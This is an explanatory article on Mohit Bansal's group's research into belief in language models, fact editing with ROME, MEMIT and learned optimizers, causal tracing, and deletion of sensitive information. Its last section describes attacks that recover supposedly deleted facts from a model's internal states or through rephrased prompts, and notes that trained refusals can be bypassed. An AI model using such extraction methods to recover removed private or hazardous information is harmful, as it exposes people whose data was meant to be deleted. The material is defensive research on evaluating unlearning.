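# Mohit Bansal on model editing, localization and updating beliefs in language models

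## Bansal's research and the 2021 study of whether language models have beliefs

Mohit Bansal is a computer scientist at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill who works on natural language processing, the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with human language. Bansal's CV lists a PhD at Berkeley under Dan Klein, three years at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, and UNC from 2016. He is now Parker Distinguished Professor there, directs the MURGe-Lab, and leads core AI research at ENGAGE, an institute funded by the US National Science Foundation. Most of his more than 340 papers are on other topics, such as models that work with images and video. But between 2021 and 2024 he and his students wrote four papers about the facts a language model learns in training: whether they amount to beliefs, where the model stores them, whether they can be deleted, and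 what it would take to revise them rationally. Peter Hase was first author of three. He finished his PhD in 2024, did a residency at the AI company Anthropic and, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Peter Hase*, now works on that foundation's interpretability program and has a visiting post at Stanford. Vaidehi Patil, Bansal's PhD student since 2022, was first author of the paper on deletion. Elias Stengel-Eskin, a postdoc who co-wrote the paper on rational revision, has since joined the faculty of the University of Texas at Austin.

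Much of Bansal's other work with Hase checks whether popular ways of measuring models measure what people think they do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) had 32 undergraduates predict a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations of its behavior. Of five kinds of explanation, one clearly improved predictions on tables of data (by 11 points), and another clearly helped people predict the effect of changing an input (by 9.5 points). People's ratings of an explanation did not predict whether it helped them. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) found a problem with explanations that rank words by importance. Researchers usually test these explanations by deleting words and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. But texts with deleted words are unlike the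 training data, so the model's response partly reflects accidents such as its random starting weights. Hase, Xie and Bansal addressed this by adding such texts to the training data, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams, Bansal and colleagues (2019) paid people to write sentences that a model would misjudge when deciding whether one text follows from another. They did this for three rounds, retraining on the results, and untrained writers could still fool the best models in the last round. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) studied scalable oversight, the problem of training a model on questions too hard for people to label reliably. Models trained only on easy labeled examples usually achieved 70 to 100% of the improvement on hard questions that training on hard examples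 would have produced.

In Endeavors' *Mohit Bansal* (2020), a short interview, Bansal said that when models are used in high-stakes settings, people may not know whether a model reached its conclusion "for the right reason or by exploiting a wrong, biased reason". He said that forcing a model to explain its reasoning is a way to make it more trustworthy, and summed up his research in five words as "AI that you can trust". On local radio, he discussed how much personality a conversational agent should have. Chapelboro quotes him on the "thin boundary" between a polite agent and a therapist, "which we don't want".

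### Weights, facts and edits

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. In each layer, an attention part carries information between words, and then a feed-forward part, or MLP layer, processes each position separately. Researchers often describe the MLP layers as a store of facts, and two well-known editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, change the weights in these layers directly.

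Experiments are easier when facts share a format, such as the fact triple, which has a subject, a relation and an object (Paris, is located in, France). Model editing means changing a trained model's weights so that it gives a new answer on a chosen fact while its other answers stay correct. Retraining could also teach the model the new answer, but it is very expensive, and facts keep changing.

Suppose a model names the wrong team for the player Ali Kanaan. An edit must make the model answer "Sporting Al Riyadi Beirut" when asked "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" It must also carry over to paraphrases, such as "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?", and leave the model's answers about other facts unchanged, including other facts about Ali Kanaan. The last requirement is the hardest because a network does not store each fact in a separate place, so any change to the weights may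 alter other answers.

### Why the authors chose the word "belief"

Filan (2024) introduced an AXRP podcast interview, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, by asking whether language models have beliefs and whether those beliefs have locations that one could edit. Hase had started work on the first question in 2021. In *(Old) News*, Hase dates an internship at Meta's AI laboratory to that summer. The preprint *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) followed in November, with mostly Meta co-authors. The final version, *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models* (Hase, Diab and colleagues, 2023), was published at EACL, a computational linguistics conference. It has the same figures as the preprint, but its title no longer asks whether models have beliefs.

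On a traditional view, knowledge is justified true belief, so saying that a model knows something implies that its belief is true and justified. Hase and colleagues wanted to make a weaker claim, so they used the word "belief" instead. That word also suits model editing better, because the answers most in need of an edit are false, and a false answer cannot be knowledge.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, a preprint by Hase, Diab and colleagues, opens with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition of a belief as an informational state decoupled from any motivational state. By that definition even thermostats have beliefs, and in slides for a talk the researchers accordingly answer the title's question "Yes". Because so broad a definition reveals little about language models, the experiments use a stricter standard, adapted from philosophical work on ascribing beliefs to animals. A model's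 answers should stay the same when a question is reworded, and they should be consistent with what they entail. When one answer changes, the answers that depend on it should change too, and unrelated ones should not. A model can meet this standard more or less fully, so belief in the study's sense is a matter of degree.

The authors illustrate the standard with a model that labels the statement "A viper is a vertebrate" false and is then edited to label it true. The edited model should also label "Vipers are vertebrates" true, because it is a paraphrase, and "A viper has a brain" true, because vertebrates have brains. Its answer to "A viper is venomous" should not change, because being a vertebrate doesn't determine whether an animal is venomous. The authors call such statements, which share the edited statement's subject but don't depend on its truth, local neutral data. The model's answers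 about unrelated facts, such as "Chile is a country", should also stay the same. Earlier work on editing had mostly checked paraphrases and random facts. The study added the entailed and neutral facts, which proved the most difficult.

### How consistent the small models were

Bansal and his co-authors used RoBERTa-base and BART-base, which each have a little over 100 million weights and were small even by the standards of 2021. They trained the models further on true/false claims or short factual questions, and measured their consistency before making any edits.

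On zsRE, a set of questions about relations between entities in Wikipedia, the models gave the same answer to two paraphrases of a question 69.5% of the time. On Wikidata5m, which consists of fact triples with the object missing, they did so 25.8% of the time. On zsRE, the models were more consistent across paraphrases when they answered the original question correctly (92%) than when they got it wrong (61%). Their wrong answers were often closer to guesses that changed with the phrasing than to settled false beliefs.

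The researchers tested logical consistency with LeapOfThought, a set of paired statements in which one entails the other. When a model correctly classified a premise such as "A viper is a vertebrate", it also correctly classified the entailed statement, here "A viper has a brain", 85.6% of the time. A model could score this well by knowing both facts separately, without inferring one from the other. The contrapositive helps check for this, because a model that connects the two facts should label "A viper is a vertebrate" false if it labels "A viper has a brain" false. The models did so in 16.5% of such cases, roughly what one would expect if the two answers were largely unrelated and the models mostly got the premises right on their own.

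### Training one network to edit another

The obvious way to edit is gradient descent, the procedure that trained the model to begin with. One computes how each weight would have to shift to make the wanted answer likelier, shifts them all a little, and repeats until the answer changes. Nothing in this protects other facts. In 2021 De Cao, Aziz and Titov had therefore proposed KnowledgeEditor, a second network that takes in the gradient and puts out a better-behaved change to the weights. The general name for such a network is a learned optimizer. In symbols,

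θ* = θ + g(x, ŷ, y*, θ)

where θ stands for the model's weights before the edit and θ* for those after it, x for the input, ŷ for the current answer, y* for the wanted one, and g for the learned optimizer.

Hase and colleagues kept this architecture and changed how to train it. Their optimizer takes several small steps where the original training used a single large one, and its training objective, SLAG (Sequential, Local, and Generalizing), has a term for each thing an edit should do:

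L = λ₁·Task(main input) + λ₂·Task(paraphrases) + λ₃·Task(entailed facts) + λ₄·KL(neutral facts) + λ₅·KL(random facts)

Training reduces L, and the λs set how much each term counts. "Task" is the ordinary training loss, which is high when the edited model gives the wanted answer a low probability. The main-input term is therefore low when the edit works, the paraphrase term when the edit carries over to other wordings, and the entailment term when the model also gives the answers that follow from the edit. "KL", the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from their values before the edit. The KL terms penalize any movement on neutral facts about the same subject and on facts drawn at random. Because they measure change rather than accuracy, they preserve the model's wrong answers on these facts as well as its right ones.

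The method is "sequential" because it sums this loss over a series of edits, each starting from the weights left by the previous one. This trains the learned optimizer to edit models it has already altered, which developers need if they correct errors as they turn up.

Hase and colleagues tuned the terms of the full formula separately for each data set and used only those that helped and for which they had data. According to their slides, the paraphrase and neutral terms helped on Wikidata5m, but the paraphrase term did not help on zsRE. The entailment term, which most directly encodes logical consistency, did not help on LeapOfThought, the only data set with entailed facts to train on.

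### What the edits did

Earlier evaluations measured how often an editing method could replace a model's answer with another that the model already ranked as likely, whether or not it was true. Hase and colleagues tested the harder task of replacing wrong answers with correct ones. On zsRE, the same kind of optimizer succeeded 97.4% of the time with the model's own alternatives and 94.5% of the time with correct answers. The gap is modest but well outside the margin of error, and Hase and colleagues concluded that past work had overestimated how well such methods fix models.

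A single edit by plain gradient descent changed the chosen answer at least 98% of the time on every data set, usually more often than the learned optimizers did. But on Wikidata5m, it left only 41% of the answers to neutral questions about the same subject unchanged. SLAG raised that to 48%, so correcting one fact about a person still changed about half of the model's other answers about them. Edits did make the corrected fact more belief-like. On zsRE, paraphrase consistency for wrong answers rose from 61% before a SLAG edit to 95% after it.

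Ten edits in a row were much harder, as the results for zsRE and for FEVER, a collection of true/false claims, show.

| Data set and method | Edits that succeeded | Other answers unchanged | Change in accuracy on other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| zsRE, gradient descent | 82.7% | 40.5% | −2.4 points |
| zsRE, SLAG trained on sequences | 87.6% | 47.2% | −1.7 points |
| zsRE, optimizer trained on single edits | 0.1% | 0.05% | −21.0 points |
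| FEVER, gradient descent | 92.8% | 91.9% | +1.2 points |
| FEVER, SLAG trained on sequences | 91.3% | 70.3% | −12.0 points |
| FEVER, optimizer trained on single edits | 74.1% | 39.9% | −27.1 points |

(The preprint labels the 0.1% result as SLAG trained on single edits; the published version files it under KnowledgeEditor.)

An optimizer trained only on an unedited model ruined the zsRE model within ten edits. Training on sequences of edits fixed this, but the headline figure of 87.6% doesn't show that more than half of the model's other answers on zsRE also changed. Accuracy barely fell, probably because it was already low. The model that the first optimizer ruined lost 21 points when practically every answer changed, which suggests that the original was right only about a fifth of the time. Most of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another. On Wikidata5m, ten edits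 with SLAG left 7% of the neutral answers unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent was the better choice on both true/false data sets because it kept far more of the model's accuracy.

### Belief graphs

If editing one of a model's answers changes others, the pattern of changes might show how the model's beliefs are connected. Hase and colleagues used this idea to build the belief graph, in which each statement is a node. They flip the model's answer on one statement, check its answers on all the others, and draw an arrow from the edited statement to every statement whose answer changed. Then they undo the edit and move on to the next statement.

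For FEVER this gave a graph of 10,444 statements and 1.88 million arrows, or about 180 for each statement. Every statement was connected to at least one other, and some had far more connections than most. Five percent of edits flipped more than 390 other answers each, and 5% of statements flipped in response to edits of more than 1,088 others. Bansal and his coauthors describe such statements as "core" beliefs. But they could find no reason for individual links, and they write that whether changing one belief changes another "appears essentially random". The part of the graph they print includes statements about Middle-earth, the Chrysler Building, the date of Bessie Smith's death and the writer of *Despicable Me 2*. When editing A changed B and editing B changed C, editing A changed C 67% of the time on FEVER and 24% on LeapOfThought. They would expect 100% from a logically consistent model.

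The graph may not show that the model's beliefs are jumbled, because each arrow records the joint effect of the model and the editing method. The method here was gradient descent, which changes the weights without regard to other facts. A clumsy edit could produce nonsensical links even in a model whose beliefs were coherent. Bansal and his coauthors partly acknowledge this in their slides, where they qualify the finding of limited consistency with "According to update methods we have currently". Separating the two explanations would require an editing method that reliably avoids damaging other beliefs, and the study's results show that none of the methods it tried does so.

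Hase kept the notion of belief in the abstract for a later talk at the University of Chicago. He argued that core knowledge about the world determines a model's downstream behavior, so that behavior can be explained in terms of "beliefs". Researchers can then use editing as an experimental tool, changing a belief to see whether the behavior changes too.

### Belief in far more capable models

Hase and colleagues expected that larger models might be more consistent. They also acknowledged as a limitation that they counted a belief as changed only when the model's top answer changed, ignoring shifts in its probabilities. Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) addresses both points. It tests nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and treats a belief as a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. It looks for coherence among many responses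 to the same uncertain question, rather than among answers about different facts as Hase and colleagues did.

Each model gets 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment will score higher. Some prompts ask for a probability, and others ask for a decision, sometimes with stakes. For example, missing a true case might be twice as bad as a false alarm, or a bet might gain two points if it wins and lose one otherwise. Both imply that the model should act when the probability exceeds one third, and a third version of the prompt states that threshold directly.

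Smolin and Wilder then suppose that a single hidden number, z, lies behind all 16 responses. For each yes-or-no decision they assume

logit Pr(yes) = α + β·logit(z), with β above zero

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds. The constraint on β means that more confidence must always make "yes" likelier, and this is what entitles them to call z a belief rather than an arbitrary code. They infer z from some of a model's responses and use it to predict the rest.

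This works well for the most capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and for the strongest models they remain accurate when the framing or the whole field is new. Adding a second hidden number doesn't detectably improve them. When one of the best models is asked for a probability, its answer has over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined. Weaker models are noisier and more easily swayed by framing, and they often need more confidence to act when the choice is presented as a bet. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of highly capable models, but acknowledge that a skeptic could accept every result and still reject the word.

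The rise in coherence with capability fits the expectation in the 2021 study, and it suggests that the poor scores of RoBERTa and BART reflect the limits of small models more than those of language models in general. But Smolin and Wilder never change one belief to see which others change, so their work doesn't test the links between facts, where the small models did worst.

One of their experiments also complicates the idea of changing a belief by changing weights. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about each case several times, and asked repeatedly for a probability after each line of reasoning. Although the weights stayed the same, about half of the variation in a model's answers on a given case came from which line of reasoning it happened to write.

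## Does knowing where a fact is stored help to change it?

In the 2021 study, Bansal and his co-authors edited models without first looking for the weights that held each fact. A few months later, researchers at MIT, Northeastern University and the Technion proposed first identifying the part of the model responsible for recalling a fact, which is called localization, and then changing only that part. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether localization helps with editing and found that the best-known method for locating facts gives almost no guidance about which layer to edit. Hase did the work as a student researcher at Google, and the paper appeared at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference.

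### Causal Tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced Causal Tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. The method runs a model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt as it stands. The researcher saves its internal states, the vectors of numbers it computes for each word at each layer.
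2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about.
3. In the restored run, the subject is noisy again, but the researcher puts one saved state back in its place and lets the model compute everything after it.

If the right answer becomes likely again, the restored state must carry information about it. The tracing effect is the rise in the right answer's probability from the second run to the third. Hase and colleagues divide it by the probability lost to the noise:

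fractional effect = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

In their example, the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. Suppose restoring one state raised it to 0.40 (an invented figure). The fractional effect would be (0.40 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.43. A value of 0 means restoring the state recovers none of the lost probability, and 1 means it recovers all of it.

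Repeating the third run for every word and layer gives a grid of effects. A single MLP layer contributes little, so researchers usually restore several neighboring layers together.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. Noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 points on average. Restoring one state at layer 15, at the last word of the subject, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that word recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. They concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall a subject's properties as the model processes the end of the subject's name. This conclusion goes a step beyond the measurement. Tracing restores states, which exist only while the model processes a prompt, but the conclusion is about the weights that produce them.

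### How ROME and MEMIT write a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table. A key vector that represents the subject goes in, and a value vector that represents its properties comes out. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first computes the key, k*, by averaging the layer's activations at the end of the subject's name over several random contexts. Next it searches for a value, v*, that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", since the building should remain a tower. Finally, ROME changes the matrix W so that k* retrieves v*:

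Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator of Λ is the difference between ROME's target output and the current one, and multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. C summarizes the keys that the layer normally receives, estimated from Wikipedia text, and using it keeps the disturbance to other facts small. The added matrix has rank one, so it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the layer's output, in proportion to how well the layer's activations match one pattern.

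MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It calculates what the model's state should be at the last of these layers, then edits the layers in order, each supplying an equal share of the remaining change. After 10,000 edits to the model GPT-J, 96.7% of the new answers were correct with MEMIT, compared with 21.0% when ROME made the edits one after another.

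ROME and MEMIT both use tracing to decide where to edit. Averaged traces pointed to the early and middle layers, so ROME's default in GPT-J is layer 6 of 28, and MEMIT edits a block of six layers around it. Both work well there, but this doesn't show that tracing was needed to choose the layers, since others might have worked as well. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact. They compared layers only by averages over many facts.

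### Comparing traces and edits fact by fact

Hase and colleagues made the comparison for individual facts in GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. The facts came from CounterFact, a data set built to test ROME. Each entry has a prompt, paraphrases of it, prompts about similar subjects and a false answer for the edit to install. For the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", the edit should replace "Spain" with "Sweden". They took a tenth of the data set and kept the 652 facts that GPT-J already completed correctly. They then edited each fact at nine different layers (1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28).

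They measured success mainly by the rewrite score:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new answer. The score is the rise in that probability as a share of the largest rise possible. For the tracing effect they restored five neighboring layers at a time and took the largest effect at any word.

Facts with strong traces at layer 6 were very slightly harder to change there, with a correlation of −0.13 between trace strength and edit success. If tracing were a guide to editing, they should have been easier to change. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Many facts had their strongest traces at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, yet edits inside that range changed them.

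A regression over all the layers led to the same conclusion. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

### Editing tasks that resemble tracing

Installing a false answer may simply be the wrong task to compare with tracing, which measures the recovery of a true one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other tasks:

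- Tracing Reversal replaces the right answer with whatever the model said when the subject was noisy.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of the right answer.
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of the right answer further.
- Fact Forcing raises the probability of the right answer when the subject is noisy, just as it is in tracing.

They ran each task with ROME, with MEMIT on five layers, and with constrained fine-tuning of one or five layers. Constrained fine-tuning is gradient descent with a limit on how far each weight can move.

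Tracing added at most 3.2 points to the variance explained, raising it from 63.4% to 66.6% for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning of five layers. Hase and colleagues attribute this small gain to the noisy input, since the choice of answer and the direction of the change made little difference in the other tasks. Fact Forcing has little practical use, because nobody needs to correct a model's answers about scrambled subjects. For Fact Erasure, the task closest to the deletion problem that Bansal later studied with Patil, tracing added at most 0.3 points.

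### How much was there to explain?

The 94.7% figure is less informative than it looks because it mostly reflects the difference between the last layer, layer 28, and the others. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. The regression errors in the paper imply that the rewrite scores had a standard deviation of about 0.32, close to the 0.31 that eight layers with perfect scores and a ninth with a score of zero would give. Tracing therefore had very little variance left to explain. The correlation of −0.13 has a similar weakness, because it compares edits at layer 6, nearly all of which worked.

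The other methods and measures provide a better test. These are the results for the original task of installing a false answer:

| Score and editing method | Variance explained by layer | By layer and tracing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite, ROME | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Rewrite, MEMIT | 67.7% | 67.8% |
| Rewrite, fine-tuning of one layer | 75.6% | 75.8% |
| Rewrite, fine-tuning of five layers | 77.5% | 77.7% |
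| Paraphrase, ROME | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| Neighborhood, ROME | 1.1% | 1.5% |

The finding that tracing is a poor guide to editing doesn't depend on ROME's near-perfect scores. With fine-tuning, the layer left almost a quarter of the variance in rewrite score unexplained, and tracing accounted for 0.2 percentage points of that. With MEMIT, the layer left almost a third unexplained, and tracing accounted for 0.1 points. The layer explained far less of the variance in paraphrase score, which measures whether the new answer carries over to other wordings, and tracing added 2.4 points.

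The choice of layer matters a great deal for the rewrite score, but it explains almost none of the variation in the neighborhood score, which measures whether answers about similar subjects stay the same. The best layer also depends on the goal. Hase and colleagues tested how well an edited model still predicted descriptions of the subject that it had written before the edit. On this measure, editing later layers generally worked better than editing the early ones that ROME and MEMIT use.

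The result for tracing held in further checks, including ones with a second data set (zsRE), a second model (GPT-2 XL) and a different localization method, which sets states to zero instead of restoring them. Hase and colleagues also considered that a fact might be spread so widely that any layer holds part of it, so they repeated the analysis on 74 facts whose traces were concentrated in a few layers. For these facts, tracing added 0.2 points for ROME.

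### The authors' explanation

Hase and colleagues conclude that finding where a model carries information about a fact is a different problem from finding where to edit it. Tracing shows where the model carries that information as it processes a prompt, but the best place to change the weights to alter the answer may be somewhere else.

They suggest that this is possible because each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a large enough change at one layer could override what five or ten others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is close to an earlier conjecture by Meng and colleagues, although the two groups disagree about how surprising it is. Both cite a 2021 study of the model BERT by Zhao and colleagues, one as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect and the other as evidence that arbitrary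 swaps do great damage.

Hase and colleagues credit Causal Tracing with drawing attention to the last word of the subject, where ROME does work better than at other words. But they warn that many studies locate a behavior, edit the model at that location and treat a successful edit as confirmation, though it confirms very little if edits elsewhere also succeed.

They also acknowledge that they used only short English prompts about simple relations, two models of at most 6 billion weights, and a few methods that work on whole layers. They think interpretability research will probably improve editing eventually.

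### How an edit can work in the wrong layer

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) offers a mechanism for these results. An MLP layer computes a long list of activations and multiplies it by an output matrix to get a shorter one. Many patterns in the long list therefore have no effect on the output. These patterns may still differ between subjects, so the layer can contain a signal that identifies the Space Needle even if the layer plays no part in recalling where the Space Needle is.

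A rank-one edit can use that signal by adding a(bᵀx) to the layer's output, where x is the activations, b is the pattern to detect and a is the vector to write. The edit works if b picks out the subject and a pushes later layers toward "Paris". Makelov and colleagues call this activating a dormant pathway. They expect to find one in any MLP layer between the parts of the network that actually handle the fact.

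They tested the idea by imitating ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL with an intervention on a single direction in a layer's activations. The imitation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that the output matrix normally ignores, every rewrite score fell below 0.001, so the imitated edits depended on a signal that the original model discards. In a separate task, where a model must choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence, they found directions that changed the answer even after they replaced the layer's weights with random numbers.

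Each of these layers might instead contain two real contributions that normally cancel out, with the edit disturbing the balance. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out, but they think such exact cancellation is unlikely in layer after layer. Their comparison with ROME also relies on the rewrite score and a measure of overall change to the model, and doesn't test whether related facts change as they should.

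An example from Benz, Stöpler and colleagues' *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fits the idea that an edit bypasses the model's usual way of recalling a fact. They looked at which words GPT-2 XL favors at each layer after "Elon Musk was born in". Before the edit, the first hint of South Africa appeared at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top candidate at layer 24. A fact learned in the ordinary way would presumably have emerged at about the same depth as the old one.

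### Edits at random locations

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the same inference on a different behavior, truthfulness, and a different component, the attention head. Attention heads are the small units that make up the attention part of a layer, and their model, Alpaca-7B, has 1,024 of them. An earlier method had made the model more truthful by picking out the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones and shifting those activations.

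When Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, random sets of 16 often did as well as the 16 chosen heads. Both came close to fine-tuning that wasn't restricted to particular heads. The chosen heads had done much better than random sets with the earlier method's shifts, but that method computes its shifts from the same activations it uses to choose the heads, which could give the chosen heads an unfair advantage. Wang and Veitch then edited 24 random heads one at a time. Five of them each matched unrestricted fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out as a good detector of truth.

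The chosen heads still did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which measure the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers rather than the answers it writes. Wang and Veitch acknowledge that these heads may have some special connection to what the model "knows". Their study covers one model and one behavior, but it shows, as the work on ROME could not, that a location can look special merely because the edits tried elsewhere were poor.

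### Choosing a layer in 2026

Most language models write one word after another, but masked diffusion models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using the context on both sides. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested whether tracing and MEMIT also work on these models. Tracing again pointed to early and middle MLP layers at the last word of the subject. In LLaDA, the layers with the strongest traces were also the best to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where the traces had faded. Faulty tracing probably doesn't explain this, since two other localization methods agreed almost perfectly with tracing in Dream.

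The 0.98 is compatible with Hase and colleagues' result because averages can agree even when individual cases don't. Park and Jo compared averages across layers, as Meng and colleagues had done, while the 2023 study tested whether a particular fact's trace predicts how well that fact can be edited. But the result for Dream shows that even the averages can be a poor guide, and Park and Jo chose their layers by trying them out.

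Traces of individual facts may also be unstable. Benz and colleagues traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL with three different wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, two wordings gave layers 18 and 14. If these few examples reflect a general pattern, it could partly explain the missing correlation in the 2023 study, since a noisy measurement predicts little even when what it measures matters. It would also make tracing less useful for choosing a layer for each fact.

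Choosing a separate layer for each fact may bring little gain anyway. In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) edited each fact at every layer and recorded which layer worked best. They compared these results, which benefit from hindsight, with those from the best single layer for a whole data set. For GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, edits succeeded 98.7% of the time with the single layer and 100% with the best layer for each fact. The gap was larger on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where the rates were 82.6% and 89.0%. Editing at the layer chosen by Causal Tracing gave 68.9% on WikiBio.

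Datta and colleagues also found a way to pick a good layer that takes less computation. Their method, Layer Gradient Analysis, computes gradients for the old and new answers on a sample of facts and combines them into a score for each layer, without making any edits. Layers chosen this way gave better edits than layers chosen by tracing, across several models and editing methods. A gradient measures how the model's output would respond to a small change in its weights, which is much more relevant to editing a fact than where the fact is stored.

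## Can a fact be deleted from a language model?

An edit succeeds when the model gives the new answer, but a deletion succeeds only if nobody can recover the old answer, even by examining the model's internal states. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) tested ROME and MEMIT by this standard and found that they could often still recover the "deleted" answer. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2024.

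### The case for changing the weights

AI companies usually stop models from revealing sensitive information through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on ratings of its answers. Patil and colleagues object that this teaches a model to withhold information it still has. A cleverly written prompt may get around the training, and if the weights are public, anyone with the right skills can look for the information inside the model. The researchers find it troubling that a model might be able to describe how to make a bioweapon and only be trained not to. People may also have a legal right to have their data removed. The researchers doubt that RLHF would satisfy such a right, although they admit that "deleting" data from a language model has no clear definition.

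Filtering the training data would avoid these problems, but sensitive information is hard to find in the data, and the developer would have to retrain the model. Patil and colleagues therefore argue for editing the weights directly. Their argument depends on the edit removing the information, since an edit that only hides it has the same weakness as RLHF.

### When a fact counts as deleted

Earlier studies counted an extraction as successful only if it produced the right answer in one shot. Patil and colleagues allow a budget of B candidates:

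AttackSuccess@B = (facts whose answer is among the B candidates) / (facts tested)

Suppose someone asks a company to delete their phone number from its model, but a stranger can still get the model to produce ten numbers, one of which is right. The stranger can call all ten. Similarly, a thief can try several passwords, and a harasser can write to several email addresses. A person who wanted their work address deleted would hardly be satisfied if the model still reliably included it in a short list.

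### Why deleted answers come back

Patil and colleagues used ROME to delete 587 CounterFact facts from GPT-J, one at a time. In the main experiment, they edited the model to answer "dummy" instead of the fact. The edits were almost perfect by the usual measure, with an average rewrite score of 99.6%. But when allowed 20 candidate answers per fact, they recovered 38% of the deleted answers from the model's internal states and 29% by rephrasing the question. With a single candidate, they were right up to 18% of the time.

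An edit can change a model's final answer while leaving the old one prominent in the middle layers. In one example, "Spain" rose to the top there and then disappeared before the output. Rephrasing the question can also recover the old answer, because an edit made for one wording carries over to most paraphrases but not all of them. Someone who tries several may find one that the edit missed.

The results depended heavily on what the edit was trying to achieve. These are the figures for ROME on CounterFact, with 20 candidates and the more successful of two tests of the internal states:

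| Goal of the edit | Recovered from internal states | Recovered by rephrasing | Accuracy lost on similar facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer "dummy" | 37.7% | 29.0% | 3.8 points |
| Make the right answer unlikely | 25.4% | 22.8% | 8.7 points |
| Give a false answer | 99.8% | 20.1% | 9.6 points |
| Maximum entropy | 2.4% | 27.9% | 6.3 points |
| Make the right answer unlikely, also for paraphrases | 60.7% | 29.3% | 6.2 points |

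In the previous section's editing experiments, success meant installing a false answer. The edits in the false-answer row did this almost every time, yet the true answer could still be recovered for nearly every fact. On zsRE, the share of facts recovered was lower, at 45%.

MEMIT usually left more of the deleted facts recoverable than ROME did. When Patil and colleagues used MEMIT on zsRE with "dummy" as the new answer, they recovered 89% of the facts from the model's internal states. They suggest that spreading an edit over several layers may make it easier to undo, or that MEMIT's edits may have been weaker.

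Some of these recoveries may be guesses. A model that had never learned where a Spanish university is might still include "Spain" among 20 candidates, and the study doesn't compare against such a model. The rates are therefore better for comparing methods than for measuring how much of a fact remains.

### Defenses and their limits

The maximum-entropy defense extends the edit to the intermediate layers. At each chosen layer, one can convert the internal state into a probability p(w) for every word w in the vocabulary. The edit then maximizes the average over those layers of

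H = −Σ p(w) log p(w)

which is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is highest when all words are equally likely, so raising it stops the intermediate states from pointing to any particular answer.

This cut recovery from internal states to 2.4%, but the edit covered the same layers that the tests examined, so this is close to a best case. With MEMIT, recovery was still 39%. The defense also didn't reduce recovery through rephrasing, which stayed at 28%, because it changes the internal states only for the original wording. With the same defense and ROME, recovery through rephrasing was about 5% for GPT-2 XL but 53% for Llama-2 7B.

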